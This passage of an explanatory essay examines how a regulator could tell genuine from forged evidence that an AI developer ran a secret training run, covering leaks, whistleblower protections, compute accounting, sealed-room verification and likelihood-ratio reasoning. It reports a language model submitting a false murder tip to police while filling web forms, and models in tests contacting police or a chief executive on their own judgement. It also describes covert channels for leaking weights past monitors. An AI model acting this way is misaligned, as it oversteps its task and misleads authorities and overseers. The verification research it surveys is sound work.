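The closest AI parallel dates from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Somebody posted a letter, supposedly leaked by OpenAI staff, on the anonymous forum 4chan. According to Turing Church's *The OpenAI drama* (2023), a newsletter that took the letter seriously without vouching for it, the letter claimed that an OpenAI system had developed new mathematics to break encryption and had suggested changes to its own design.

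The letter spread alongside real reporting about a different letter. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, relays a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, who said researchers had written to the board about a project named Q* that could solve school-level mathematics. One source added that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had sent employees a memo acknowledging the project and a letter.

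Even that letter's existence was uncertain. The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter* reports that neither Reuters nor The Information had seen the letter, though both had reported on it, and that another source told The Verge it didn't exist. The reports about Q* supported the existence of a project that could do school mathematics, but they didn't mention broken encryption. Readers who already believed in Q* may have extended that belief to the letter on 4chan.

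In an interview on 30 November, Altman then seemed to confirm a leak when he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak". Turing Church quotes the remark but warns that he may not have meant the 4chan letter. The Verge's interviewer had asked about reports of a Q* breakthrough, so Altman was more probably referring to those. He also didn't say whether the leaked claims were accurate. A company may be happy for people to think its models are powerful, so the lack of a firm denial is weak evidence that the claims are true.

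The 4chan letter does poorly on these checks. It appeared on an anonymous forum as an image, with no original file, signed e-mail or named recipient who could confirm receiving it. The name Q* was already in the news, so knowing it was not evidence of inside access. The verifier would need to find a detail that only an insider could have known at the time and that later turned out to be true.

The claim about encryption was easy to test. A verifier could encrypt a random sentence with a new key and ask whoever had the system to read it. Whoever posted the letter offered no such demonstration, and no public evidence seems to have emerged since then that OpenAI had such a system. Nobody has authenticated the letter, and nobody appears to have identified its writer or proved it a forgery.

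### A hoax and a genuine leak

There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone forging an internal document to make an AI developer look dangerous. There have been hoaxes about products, however. In February 2026 a supposed insider circulated what looked like an unreleased Super Bowl advertisement for an OpenAI device, and OpenAI said it was fake.

A genuine leak the following month was easier to confirm. *Fortune* reported on a draft blog post that described Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, and warned about its cybersecurity risks. The draft was in a publicly accessible file store for Anthropic's website, so its authenticity did not depend on an anonymous person's word. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and attributed the exposure to human error. It announced Mythos Preview in April.

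The draft's origin and the company's confirmation showed that Anthropic had written the warning, and they were stronger evidence than the draft's style or content. Judging whether the model was as dangerous as the draft suggested took separate tests.

### What whistleblower channels check

The person who sent D's memo may be an honest employee, so the verifier needs to test her account without exposing her. Whistleblower schemes offer some useful rules, although they are better at discouraging lies than at detecting them.

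The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires informants who want a reward to declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer checks their identity, confirms this to the commission, and submits the report for them. The commission then knows that the informant is a real person who can be traced, but it still has to investigate the claims.

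The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, even if it proves wrong. It also requires member states to penalise those who knowingly report falsehoods. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

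Under these laws, an informant's protection depends on what she believed. That is the right test for whether to punish her, but it should not decide whether to punish D. An engineer who sees job 4417 in the scheduler and reports a secret training run deserves protection even if somebody faked the entry. If the verifier treated every mistaken report as a lie, employees who had seen only part of the evidence would learn to keep quiet.

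Informants may have good reasons to be nervous. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms and released former employees from them. An informant who signed such an agreement might well insist on anonymity or send only one page, so neither is good evidence that she is lying.

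One precaution is to have different people check the informant and the claim. A lawyer can confirm that the informant worked at D in March and had access to the scheduler. An investigator who doesn't know her name can then ask D for all its scheduler logs from February to April. Asking only about job 4417 might reveal to D who had complained.

The original memo is harder to share with D. D needs the file and its metadata to prove a forgery, but the file may contain the informant's username, and a company can give each employee a slightly different version of a sensitive document to trace leaks. A neutral examiner could study the original, give D the text and the relevant technical findings, and put D's questions to the informant through her lawyer. If D still can't test the memo properly, the verifier should use it as a lead to other records and not as grounds for a penalty.

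The investigator should also ask the insider what she saw herself, what colleagues told her and what she inferred. If she says "I saw 10,000 chips assigned to job 4417", the investigator can look for that job in the scheduler's records. "Everyone knew we were training something illegal" may be just as sincere, but it doesn't describe anything the scheduler would have recorded.

### A false tip from a language model

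On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, posing as a witness, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the submission, in which the supposed witness recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a particular street and asked the police to get in touch.

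A careful reader could have found two problems with the witness report without knowing that a machine wrote it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page had not described a suspect, so there was no description to match. The supposed witness also asked for a reply but left the contact fields blank. The street name was correct only because the model had taken it from the page.

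No investigator acted on the tip. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The Pulse of NH adds that officials did not explain why. The filter may have stopped the tip for reasons unrelated to its truth, and might just as easily have stopped one from an honest witness.

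Philadelphia police learned the source of the fake murder tip only because Anthropic told them. The company found the incident on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department called the delay unacceptable.

Accounts of the model's instructions differ. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, relaying Ars Technica, indicates that Anthropic had told the model not to submit the forms it filled in. Anthropic's report, as quoted by The Pulse of NH, says the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Search Engine Journal says the instruction to stop before submission came from a different evaluation, so the first account probably merged two incidents.

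The difference matters for judging the model, because sending the form would have been disobedience in only one of the two versions. Anthropic provisionally reads the transcript as the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

Asking who benefits would not have helped the police, because nobody benefited. A regulator with a public form for reporting AI incidents could receive a similar tip about D. The tip might name a real data centre and allege a secret training run, even though no rival, state or employee had decided to accuse D.

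An AI agent working inside a company could also make a sincere but mistaken report. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* notes that Anthropic's models have tried to contact the police in tests when asked to do something that might be illegal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a research scenario that placed Claude Opus 4.5 on a fictional safety team at Anthropic and led it to find conflicting results in a safety evaluation. After raising the matter with colleagues, the model decided to e-mail Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

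The researchers had invented the evidence to see how the model would respond. Someone who could plant documents where D's agents would read them might therefore cause a false report from inside the company whose author wasn't lying. This is an inference from the experiment, and nobody is known to have framed a developer this way. If an AI agent reports D, the verifier should ask for everything the agent read beforehand and authenticate those documents separately.

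### Cheaper forgeries

Language models have made large amounts of convincing text much cheaper to produce. A thousand pages of invented e-mails would contain about 500,000 words, or nearly 700,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, a model could write them for about $10. A person writing 1,000 words an hour would need 500 hours.

People already seem to be taking advantage of this in ordinary fraud. AppZen, a company that checks expense claims, told the *Financial Times* that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it detected in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. That figure covers only the fakes AppZen caught, and a restaurant receipt is much simpler than a company's internal correspondence.

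Models can also tailor a message to its reader. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing e-mails on 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link when an AI system had researched them and written the message, the same rate as for messages by human experts, while 12% clicked the link in a generic message. The groups were small, and getting somebody to click a link is easier than convincing a forensic examiner that a memo is genuine.

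Volume and good style should therefore count for less than they once did. A model given a few of D's real memos could imitate the writing of D's head of research. It could also check a draft for the kind of mistake that exposed the Niger letters, such as naming a minister who had left office years before. But a polished document isn't necessarily suspicious, since honest employees use the same models to write their memos.

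A better writing tool does not give a forger D's e-mail signing key, a download entry in D's server log, or a budget code that D never published. Using it to invent a thousand e-mails can also make the forger easier to catch, because each e-mail has a sender, a recipient and a time. The verifier can pick twenty at random and look for them in the recipients' mailboxes, including those of people outside D.

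## How an innocent developer can clear itself

Even if D shows that a log or memo is forged, it would still have to prove that no secret run took place. No single record can prove that, because the run might have happened on a day or a chip that the record does not cover.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

D can support its claim that it did not train the model through compute accounting, which means documenting that its declared work explains everything its chips did. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), such a proof must show that none of the declared jobs contributed to the forbidden run and that together the jobs add up to the total capacity of the data centres.

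D's 10,000 chips had 7.2 million chip-hours between them in the thirty days from 3 March. D's accounts for that month might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | 4.1 |
| Research experiments | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning existing models | 0.9 |
| Idle or under repair | 0.6 |
| Unexplained | 0.3 |
| Total | 7.2 |

Job 4417 supposedly occupied every chip all month, so the accusation can be true only if almost every line in the table is false. The accounts don't have to balance perfectly to show this. At the speed assumed earlier for D's chips, the unexplained 0.3 million chip-hours could supply about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 4% of the European threshold and less than 0.5% of the alleged run. But they would be enough for a smaller forbidden job, such as fine-tuning a model on dangerous material.

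Petrie and colleagues propose getting the figures from a second processor sealed in with each AI chip. The processor would issue signed receipts for the chip's work and could confirm that the chip was idle. D could combine thousands of receipts into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the details. This hardware still has to be developed, so D's present chips could not have produced these receipts in March.

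For existing chips, Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare declared work with capacity, and each could go wrong for an innocent developer:

- The verifier can calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. This requires an assumption about utilisation, which ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and an inefficient developer will seem to have hours left over.
- The verifier can estimate the total number of operations from power readings. If D's training programs repeat some calculations to save memory, so that the chips perform a third more operations than the declared total, a verifier who ignores the repeats will find a quarter of the operations unexplained.
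- The verifier can check whether the power readings show the pattern that each declared job should produce. D may then need to run old jobs again on similar machines to show what their patterns look like.

Someone who wants to frame D could also delete some of its compute records. If the records of 700,000 chip-hours of genuine customer work were missing, D would appear to have used about a tenth of its capacity in secret. This is an inference, since Baker and colleagues worry about developers who invent work to fill a gap in the records, not about outsiders who create the gap.

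### Why the date of a record matters

If D first produces its table in April, after the accusation, the table is weak evidence. By then, a guilty D would know which month and how many chip-hours it had to account for, and would have had time to forge matching records.

Nightly commitments in March would have made this much harder. D would have had to invent false work before knowing which month, machine or job would come under suspicion. It could not have revised the story later, and the verifier could still have tested every false entry.

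A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not how recently D made it. Baker and colleagues suggest making a job's outputs depend on a value that the verifier supplies, which would show that the outputs came after the value. If the verifier sends a random number at midnight and D publishes a hash of the outputs at one o'clock, D must have produced the outputs within that hour.

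D might also keep two sets of records, commit to both, and reveal whichever suits it. To prevent this, the commitments have to form a single numbered series with no gaps. Baker and colleagues propose that chips securely store a count of the work certificates they have issued, so that nobody can discard one unnoticed. Without such chips, D can include each night's hash in the next night's record. Replacing one record would then change every later hash, and anyone who had kept the old hashes would notice.

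### Testing the records in a sealed room

D could have committed to false records from the start, so the verifier has to test them. But D will not want to hand over its customers' questions or its weights. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to test the records without D handing these over. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and it assumes the two sides are rival states.

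The system starts with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. They sit where groups of AI servers connect to the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while D keeps the plaintext (the readable originals) and a list of which hashes belong to which job.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. D feeds the corresponding originals into a small group of isolated computers inside its own data centre. The computers confirm that the originals match the hashes, rerun the work, compare the answers and check that the work was permitted. If they find no problem, they release only the list of hashes they checked.

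The second run has to give the same answer as the first. This is hard because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that the computers can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly if D has recorded the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. An honest D that recorded one of these wrongly could fail the check.

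Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya considers it impractical to build an advanced processor that two hostile states would both trust, because thirty years of work on nuclear inspections produced only very simple processors of that kind. He would instead install at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by D, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every set would receive the same inputs, and no result could leave the room unless their outputs matched.

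### Catching a false report

D also receives a copy of everything the verifier's devices send. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, divides the light in the outgoing cable so that D and the verifier receive the same signal. D calculates the hashes from its own copy and compares them with those the tap reported.

Cankaya proposes this mainly to stop the verifier's devices from smuggling out D's secrets, but it should also protect D from being framed. If the verifier's tap reported a hash for traffic that never existed, D would notice straight away and could object long before anyone built an accusation on it. An outsider might still have to choose between D's word and the verifier's, so both sides should also deposit their copies with a neutral body each night, which Cankaya's design does not include.

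A finding requires all the computers to agree, so the verifier's machine cannot issue a false one on its own. However, a guilty D can use its machine to block a true finding. Cankaya treats disagreement as a reason to investigate but does not specify the rules of the investigation.

Rerunning large models requires fast commercial chips, which an attacker might have compromised. Under Cankaya's design, a small secure computer gives the fast chip the inputs but not the answer D claimed, then compares the chip's answer with D's itself. Without the claimed answer, a compromised chip cannot fake a match, but it could still fake a mismatch by returning nonsense, which is what someone framing D would want. D's own computers should expose this by doing the same work in parallel.

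Under one of Cankaya's rules, D fails outright if it cannot produce the original for a hash or if the original no longer matches the hash. A saboteur could therefore make an innocent D fail by corrupting a few stored files, without forging anything. D can reduce this risk by keeping a second copy of the files under a different administrator.

The complete system does not exist yet, and Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections. He also warns that attackers could practise in secret on replicas of the equipment.

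### Oxford's gateway

The MIRI design builds on *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Oxford paper covers the first half of the process, capturing and hashing the traffic, in more technical detail, but leaves the second run and the legal assessment to others. Its design would monitor all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, while the MIRI design can put a tap around a group of a few hundred chips.

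Its device, a "secure gateway", also removes places where a developer could hide a message. Every packet of internet traffic carries some numbers that the sender can choose freely, which a guilty developer could use as a code. The gateway replaces them with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate these, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing.

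Keeping the originals would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of outgoing traffic from a data centre with 100,000 chips would fill about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. In proportion, D's 10,000 chips would need about €2.25 million of disks a year. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes 200 bytes of packaging for every token and no compression.

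A verifier could work out the contents of a short message by hashing guesses and looking for a match. The researchers calculate that one specialised chip could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each piece, or hashing many pieces together.

A clean gateway record is limited evidence of innocence. The gateway is meant only to stop the results of secret work from leaving, so an accuser could reply that D trained the model and left it inside. A guilty developer could also hide information in small variations in its models' answers. The researchers estimate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reruns would close most of this channel.

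Nobody has yet tested the device on real hardware. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. The gap is less worrying than it looks, because other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that higher speed, and banks and armies already use similar parts.

### How many checks are enough

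The verifier does not have to check all 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose that each check picks one chip and one hour at random, and that D has to show what the chip was doing. If a fraction p of the chip-hours went into undeclared work, the chance that n checks find at least one of them is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the work were undeclared, 300 checks would have a 95.1% chance of finding some of it. If all 300 checks pass, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the work was undeclared. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives the approximate limit.

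The first two columns below come from Cankaya. The third applies his limits to D's capacity of about 10^25 FLOP in March. The last uses the same formula to show the risk to an honest developer whose records fail one check in a thousand for harmless reasons.

| Checks, all passed | Undeclared share is below (95% confidence) | Most FLOP that D could have hidden in March | Chance that an honest D fails at least once |
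|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3 × 10^23 | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 10^23 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 × 10^22 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10^22 | 95% |

The result depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the cluster, so 300 checks give the same percentage for a company twenty times as large as D. But that percentage represents more computing at a larger company. A company with 200,000 chips like D's could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and 1% of that would be more than twice the European threshold. The threshold is 0.4% of that total, so the company would need about 750 clean checks to rule out a run of that size.

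D needs far fewer checks to answer the actual accusation. If job 4417 had occupied all 10,000 chips for a month, any honest check of that month would expose it. If it had used only half of them, ten checks would all miss it less than once in a thousand times.

The last column of the table shows why a verifier should not treat a single failure as proof of guilt. An honest developer with a small error rate will almost certainly fail at least one of 3,000 checks. One failure in 3,000 raises the 95% limit only from 0.10% to about 0.16%, so the verifier should repeat the failed check, look for a cause and recalculate the limit.

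Someone also has to choose the samples fairly. If D chose them, it could avoid the secret work, and a hostile verifier could pick hours when D's machines were breaking down. The two sides could avoid both problems by choosing the samples with the method the Oxford gateway uses for its random numbers.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that a check always detects undeclared work. If checks detect it only half the time, 300 clean checks give a limit of about 2% instead of 1%. The formula also assumes that D fixed its records before learning which ones the verifier would choose, and that every chip-hour had the same chance of selection. Choosing jobs rather than chip-hours at random would be a mistake, because the verifier could miss one enormous job among 10,000 small ones.

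Above all, it assumes that the verifier knows about every cluster. Three thousand clean checks at D's data centre don't rule out a second one elsewhere. The MIRI and Oxford designs both rely on other methods, such as tracking chip sales, to find hidden data centres. An accuser can therefore always suggest that D has other chips. D can't disprove this by letting the verifier inspect the data centres it has disclosed, but the verifier can compare D's purchases with the sellers' records.

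Compute accounting would make an innocent D look guilty if an intruder staged a real run on D's chips. If the run took place on 3 March, D's accounts will not explain those hours, and the random checks may find training that nobody at D declared. The accounting could still help by showing how long the run lasted and which chips it used, since a job that occupied the cluster for forty minutes could not have performed 10^26 FLOP.

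### Proofs that need no sealed room

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers, so that the verifier's machines would never handle the weights or the customers' data. Proving every computation would take far too much computing power, but it might be feasible to prove a random sample.

Cankaya bases his estimate on zkLLM's speed with a 13-billion-weight model, which is 803 seconds per proof on one chip. At that rate, one chip would need just under three days to produce 300 proofs. A company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, there would be 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules, even though the proofs covered only one request in 1.6 million.

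Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, but this extrapolates well beyond the models zkLLM was tested on. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the two calculations do not match exactly. The proofs cover answers to customers, not training, so D would still have to show that such answers account for the hours in its table.

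### Refuting claims about training data

An accuser might allege that D trained its model on forbidden material, like a restricted pathogen dataset, and offer a membership inference test as evidence. This test looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular item, such as unusual confidence about it.

D could answer with a training transcript containing the checkpoints, the data used between them and the settings. The verifier would then repeat a few of the training steps. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this method, called proof-of-learning, so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves.

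Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (*Can Membership Inferencing Be Refuted?*, 2023) used such transcripts to answer membership tests. Their "proof of repudiation" is a transcript that leads to the same model without using the disputed item. The method replaces each batch that contains the item with another batch that changes the weights in almost the same way. The differences fall within the error that a verifier has to tolerate when repeating a run on different hardware. They built these proofs for models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images.

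The result is awkward for an innocent D. The researchers produced these proofs for items that really had been in the training data, so a developer can plausibly deny a membership test's result even when the test is right. This weakens the accuser's test, but it also weakens any transcript that D produces after the accusation. A transcript that D committed to during training is much better evidence, because D could not have swapped the batches later. Substitution is also harder if a verifier can repeat the training exactly.

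Other researchers have forged whole transcripts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) started from a finished model, invented the earlier checkpoints, and then adjusted the data until training on it appeared to lead from one checkpoint to the next. This took much less computing than real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), a team that included several of the method's inventors, found attacks that took even less. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works.

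An accuser could also use these attacks, since a forger who has a finished model might be able to fake the pair of checkpoints that a verifier asks for. This is an inference, because the papers are about false claims of having trained a model.

Baker and colleagues list extra checks that make forgery harder, many of them from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023). The verifier can require the developer to start from random weights and train on the data in a random order, without choosing either. This defeats attacks that need the data in a carefully arranged order. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint fits the data it was just trained on better than other data, as real models do.

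Some forgeries require the verifier to check the whole transcript. A developer could join the first half of one run to the second half of another, leaving a single false step. If the transcript has 1,000 steps, a verifier that repeats 30 of them at random has only a 3% chance of finding the join. Quickly testing every step for a sudden jump in the weights would work better. Researchers have done few experiments on these defences, and new attacks may get around them.

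### When there are no records, or no access

D may have had good reasons not to keep its customers' data. The data might include medical files or government secrets, and some AI companies offer a service that keeps no data. Cost is a poor excuse, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

They suggest compromises such as keeping the data for only a few days, storing it in the customer's own country, or keeping only a random sample that the verifier selects from the hashes. Each leaves D with less to show if it is accused a month later. Large customers could also keep their own copies. If D has kept its hashes, a hospital that used D's model in March could give its copy to a neutral examiner, who could check it against the hashes. A few large customers might account for much of the 4.1 million chip-hours in D's table.

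D's staff can also provide evidence. A month-long run on 10,000 chips would involve researchers, managers and the people who operate the cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same time, so that the company could not tell who reported something. An innocent D could offer such visits after an accusation. If fifty relevant employees say in private that their projects ran normally in March, that supports D, although a guilty company might have limited the secret to a small, loyal group.

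A refusal to give access is harder to judge. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate can be presumed to indicate a violation, as in nuclear inspections, and that an agreement could make refusal an offence in itself. Treating refusal this way is reasonable if D accepted the rules beforehand and the inspection protects its secrets, but much less so if a rival's accusation has led a regulator to demand D's weights and there is no sealed room to examine them in. The rival may even have made the accusation to obtain the weights.

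When a developer refuses a request for evidence, the verifier can learn more from what the developer offers instead. It might refuse to release its weights but let a neutral laboratory run tests on the developer's premises, or withhold customers' questions but provide the meter data and invoices. If the developer rejects every method, including those that would reveal nothing confidential, its stated reasons for refusing become hard to believe.

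### When the guilty cry forgery

Guilty developers can also claim that real evidence against them was forged, and such claims become more believable as people learn how easy it is to fake evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by invented responses in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. When the report was in writing, these false denials increased support for the politician and worked better than silence or an apology. The denials had little effect when participants saw a video of the event, and they did not reduce general trust in the media.

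Most of the evidence against D is written, so the results suggest that a false claim of forgery could persuade some of the public. But the experiments measured support for politicians, not the judgement of an investigator who can examine the original file. They also date from a time when convincing fake videos were less common, so video may not keep its advantage over text.

Tesla tried this defence in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Reuters reported that Tesla would not confirm the recordings were authentic, arguing that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about whether he had made the statements.

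Easy denials also weaken deterrence. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell: a party that needs to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the gain. Suppose cheating would earn a developer $1 billion, exposure would cost it $2 billion, and inspectors have a 95% chance of finding the evidence. The expected cost is $1.9 billion, which exceeds the gain. If the developer can escape the penalty half the times it is caught by claiming the evidence was forged, the expected cost falls to $950 million, and cheating becomes slightly profitable.

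Early commitments help a verifier tell false claims of forgery from true ones. They work better than rejecting every such claim, which would restore the deterrent but also harm developers who really have been framed. If job 4417 appears in the log that D committed to on the night of 3 March, D cannot claim that somebody added the line in April. It would have to argue that an intruder was in its systems that night, which the verifier can investigate. If the committed log does not contain the job, and the random checks show the chips doing other work, D has evidence to support its denial.

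A developer that plans to cheat may avoid making commitments so that it can later claim the evidence against it is forged. A regulator can prevent this by requiring every large developer to make commitments from the start, which would also spare an innocent developer from explaining why it volunteered.

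## Weighing the evidence and deciding how to act

A verifier can carry out all these checks and still have one piece of evidence it can't explain away. Suppose that throughout March, a power meter at D's site recorded fluctuations typical of large-scale training. The signature on the readings is valid, D denies the run, and nobody has found any sign of tampering. The verifier has to decide how likely D is to be guilty, and then how to act.

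### How the chance of forgery limits a signal

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if D is guilty, divided by the probability of seeing it if D is innocent.

An innocent D could face the meter's signal for two reasons. Somebody may have forged it, which has probability f. If nobody did, the meter may have made an honest error, which has probability m. The ratio is therefore:

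> LR = P(signal if guilty) ÷ [f + m(1 − f)]

The part in brackets can't be smaller than f, so the ratio can't be larger than 1/f. If one innocent developer in fifty would face a convincing forgery of this kind, the signal is at most fifty times as likely to appear for a guilty developer as for an innocent one, however good the meter is.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before seeing the signal, the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that D is guilty, or odds of 1 to 99. A guilty D would produce the signal 90% of the time, and an untampered meter would produce it by mistake once in 10,000 cases. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds of guilt.

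If forgery were impossible, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,000, and the odds of guilt would rise to about 91 to 1, a probability of 99%. If f is 1 in 50, the ratio falls to about 45 and the probability of guilt to 31%.

| Chance that an innocent developer faces a forged signal (f) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that D is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,500 | 97.8% |
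| 1 in 1,000 | 818 | 89.2% |
| 1 in 50 | 45 | 31.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 8.3% |

Making forgery harder would strengthen the evidence far more than improving the meter would. Reducing the meter's accidental errors from one in 10,000 to one in a million would raise the probability that D is guilty only from 31.1% to 31.2%. But f counts only forgeries that pass the verifier's checks, so if a chain of three signatures stopped 39 forgers out of 40, f would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2,000. The same signal would then mean D was 94% likely to be guilty.

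### The same problem with DNA

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, derived a formula of the same shape for criminal cases. An innocent suspect's DNA can seem to match a sample from a crime scene because the culprit happens to have the same profile, or because the laboratory made a mistake. If the laboratory always reports true matches, the likelihood ratio is:

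> LR = 1 ÷ [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

RMP is the random match probability, the chance of a coincidental match. FPP is the false positive probability, the chance that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ.

Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a large database, and the odds that he left the sample are 1 to 1,000 before the DNA result. If one person in a billion has the profile and the laboratory never makes mistakes, the match raises the odds to a million to one. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, the odds are only ten to one.

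According to the paper, juries usually heard about the first number and rarely about the second. The verifier faces a similar risk, because the meter's manufacturer can supply a precise error rate but nobody can do the same for f.

Thompson and colleagues also describe a "false positive fallacy", the belief that a test with a 1% false positive rate must be right 99% of the time when it reports a match. If the odds of a true match were 1 to 1,000 before the test, a reported match would have only about a 9% chance of being real. A verifier making the same mistake would hear that one innocent developer in fifty gets framed and conclude that D is 98% likely to be guilty.

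The paper is about mistakes, so applying its formula to deliberate forgery extends it beyond its original use. Unlike a laboratory error, a forgery can be aimed at the developer people are most ready to suspect.

### How to use a number nobody knows

No one has measured f for AI developers, and the record is too short to estimate it from. Even if investigators had followed 150 innocent developers, far more than there are companies of D's size, and found no forgeries, they could say with 95% confidence only that f was below about 1 in 50.

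The verifier can still work backwards from its decision. With the figures above, odds of ten to one require f to be below about 1 in 1,200. The verifier can then ask whether f is likely to be that low, given who could have faked the meter's readings and who would gain. If rivals and a hostile state both had a motive, and a maintenance contractor had access to the meter, f probably isn't that low.

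The starting figure of 1% matters as much. If other evidence had already put the chance of D's guilt at 10%, the signal would raise it to 83%, even with f at 1 in 50. But the verifier must not count the same evidence twice. If it first suspected D because a newspaper reported the meter readings, it can't use those readings to raise both the starting probability and the likelihood ratio.

### When a second signal helps

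Suppose the verifier also finds signed chip counts showing heavy use in March, with the same error rates as the meter. If a forger would have had to fake the counts separately, with another 1 in 50 chance of success, the likelihood ratios multiply, and D is about 95% likely to be guilty.

If whoever forged the meter readings could always forge the counts as well, the probability that D is guilty falls slightly, from about 30% to 29%, because a guilty D would produce both signals only 81% of the time. If the forger had an even chance of forging the counts too, the probability is 45%. The verifier should therefore find out who could have made both records before combining them.

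Honest errors can repeat too. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. Thompson and colleagues explain that the laboratory had misread a mixture of two people's DNA as a single profile that matched his. They warn that a second test may repeat this kind of mistake. Durham left prison in 1997, after further DNA tests excluded him.

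A guilty D could also fake evidence of innocence. Suppose random checks of D's records find only ordinary customer work. An innocent D would pass these checks 90% of the time, and a guilty D would pass 2% of the time by having prepared false records. This result is 45 times as probable if D is innocent, which cancels the meter's signal and returns the probability of guilt to about 1%. If a guilty D could easily have prepared false records, the same result would be much weaker evidence of innocence.

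### Deterrence when attribution is uncertain

How the verifier treats doubtful evidence also affects other developers, because they can see what it takes to escape blame. Researchers have studied this problem for cyberattacks, whose victims often can't be sure who attacked them.

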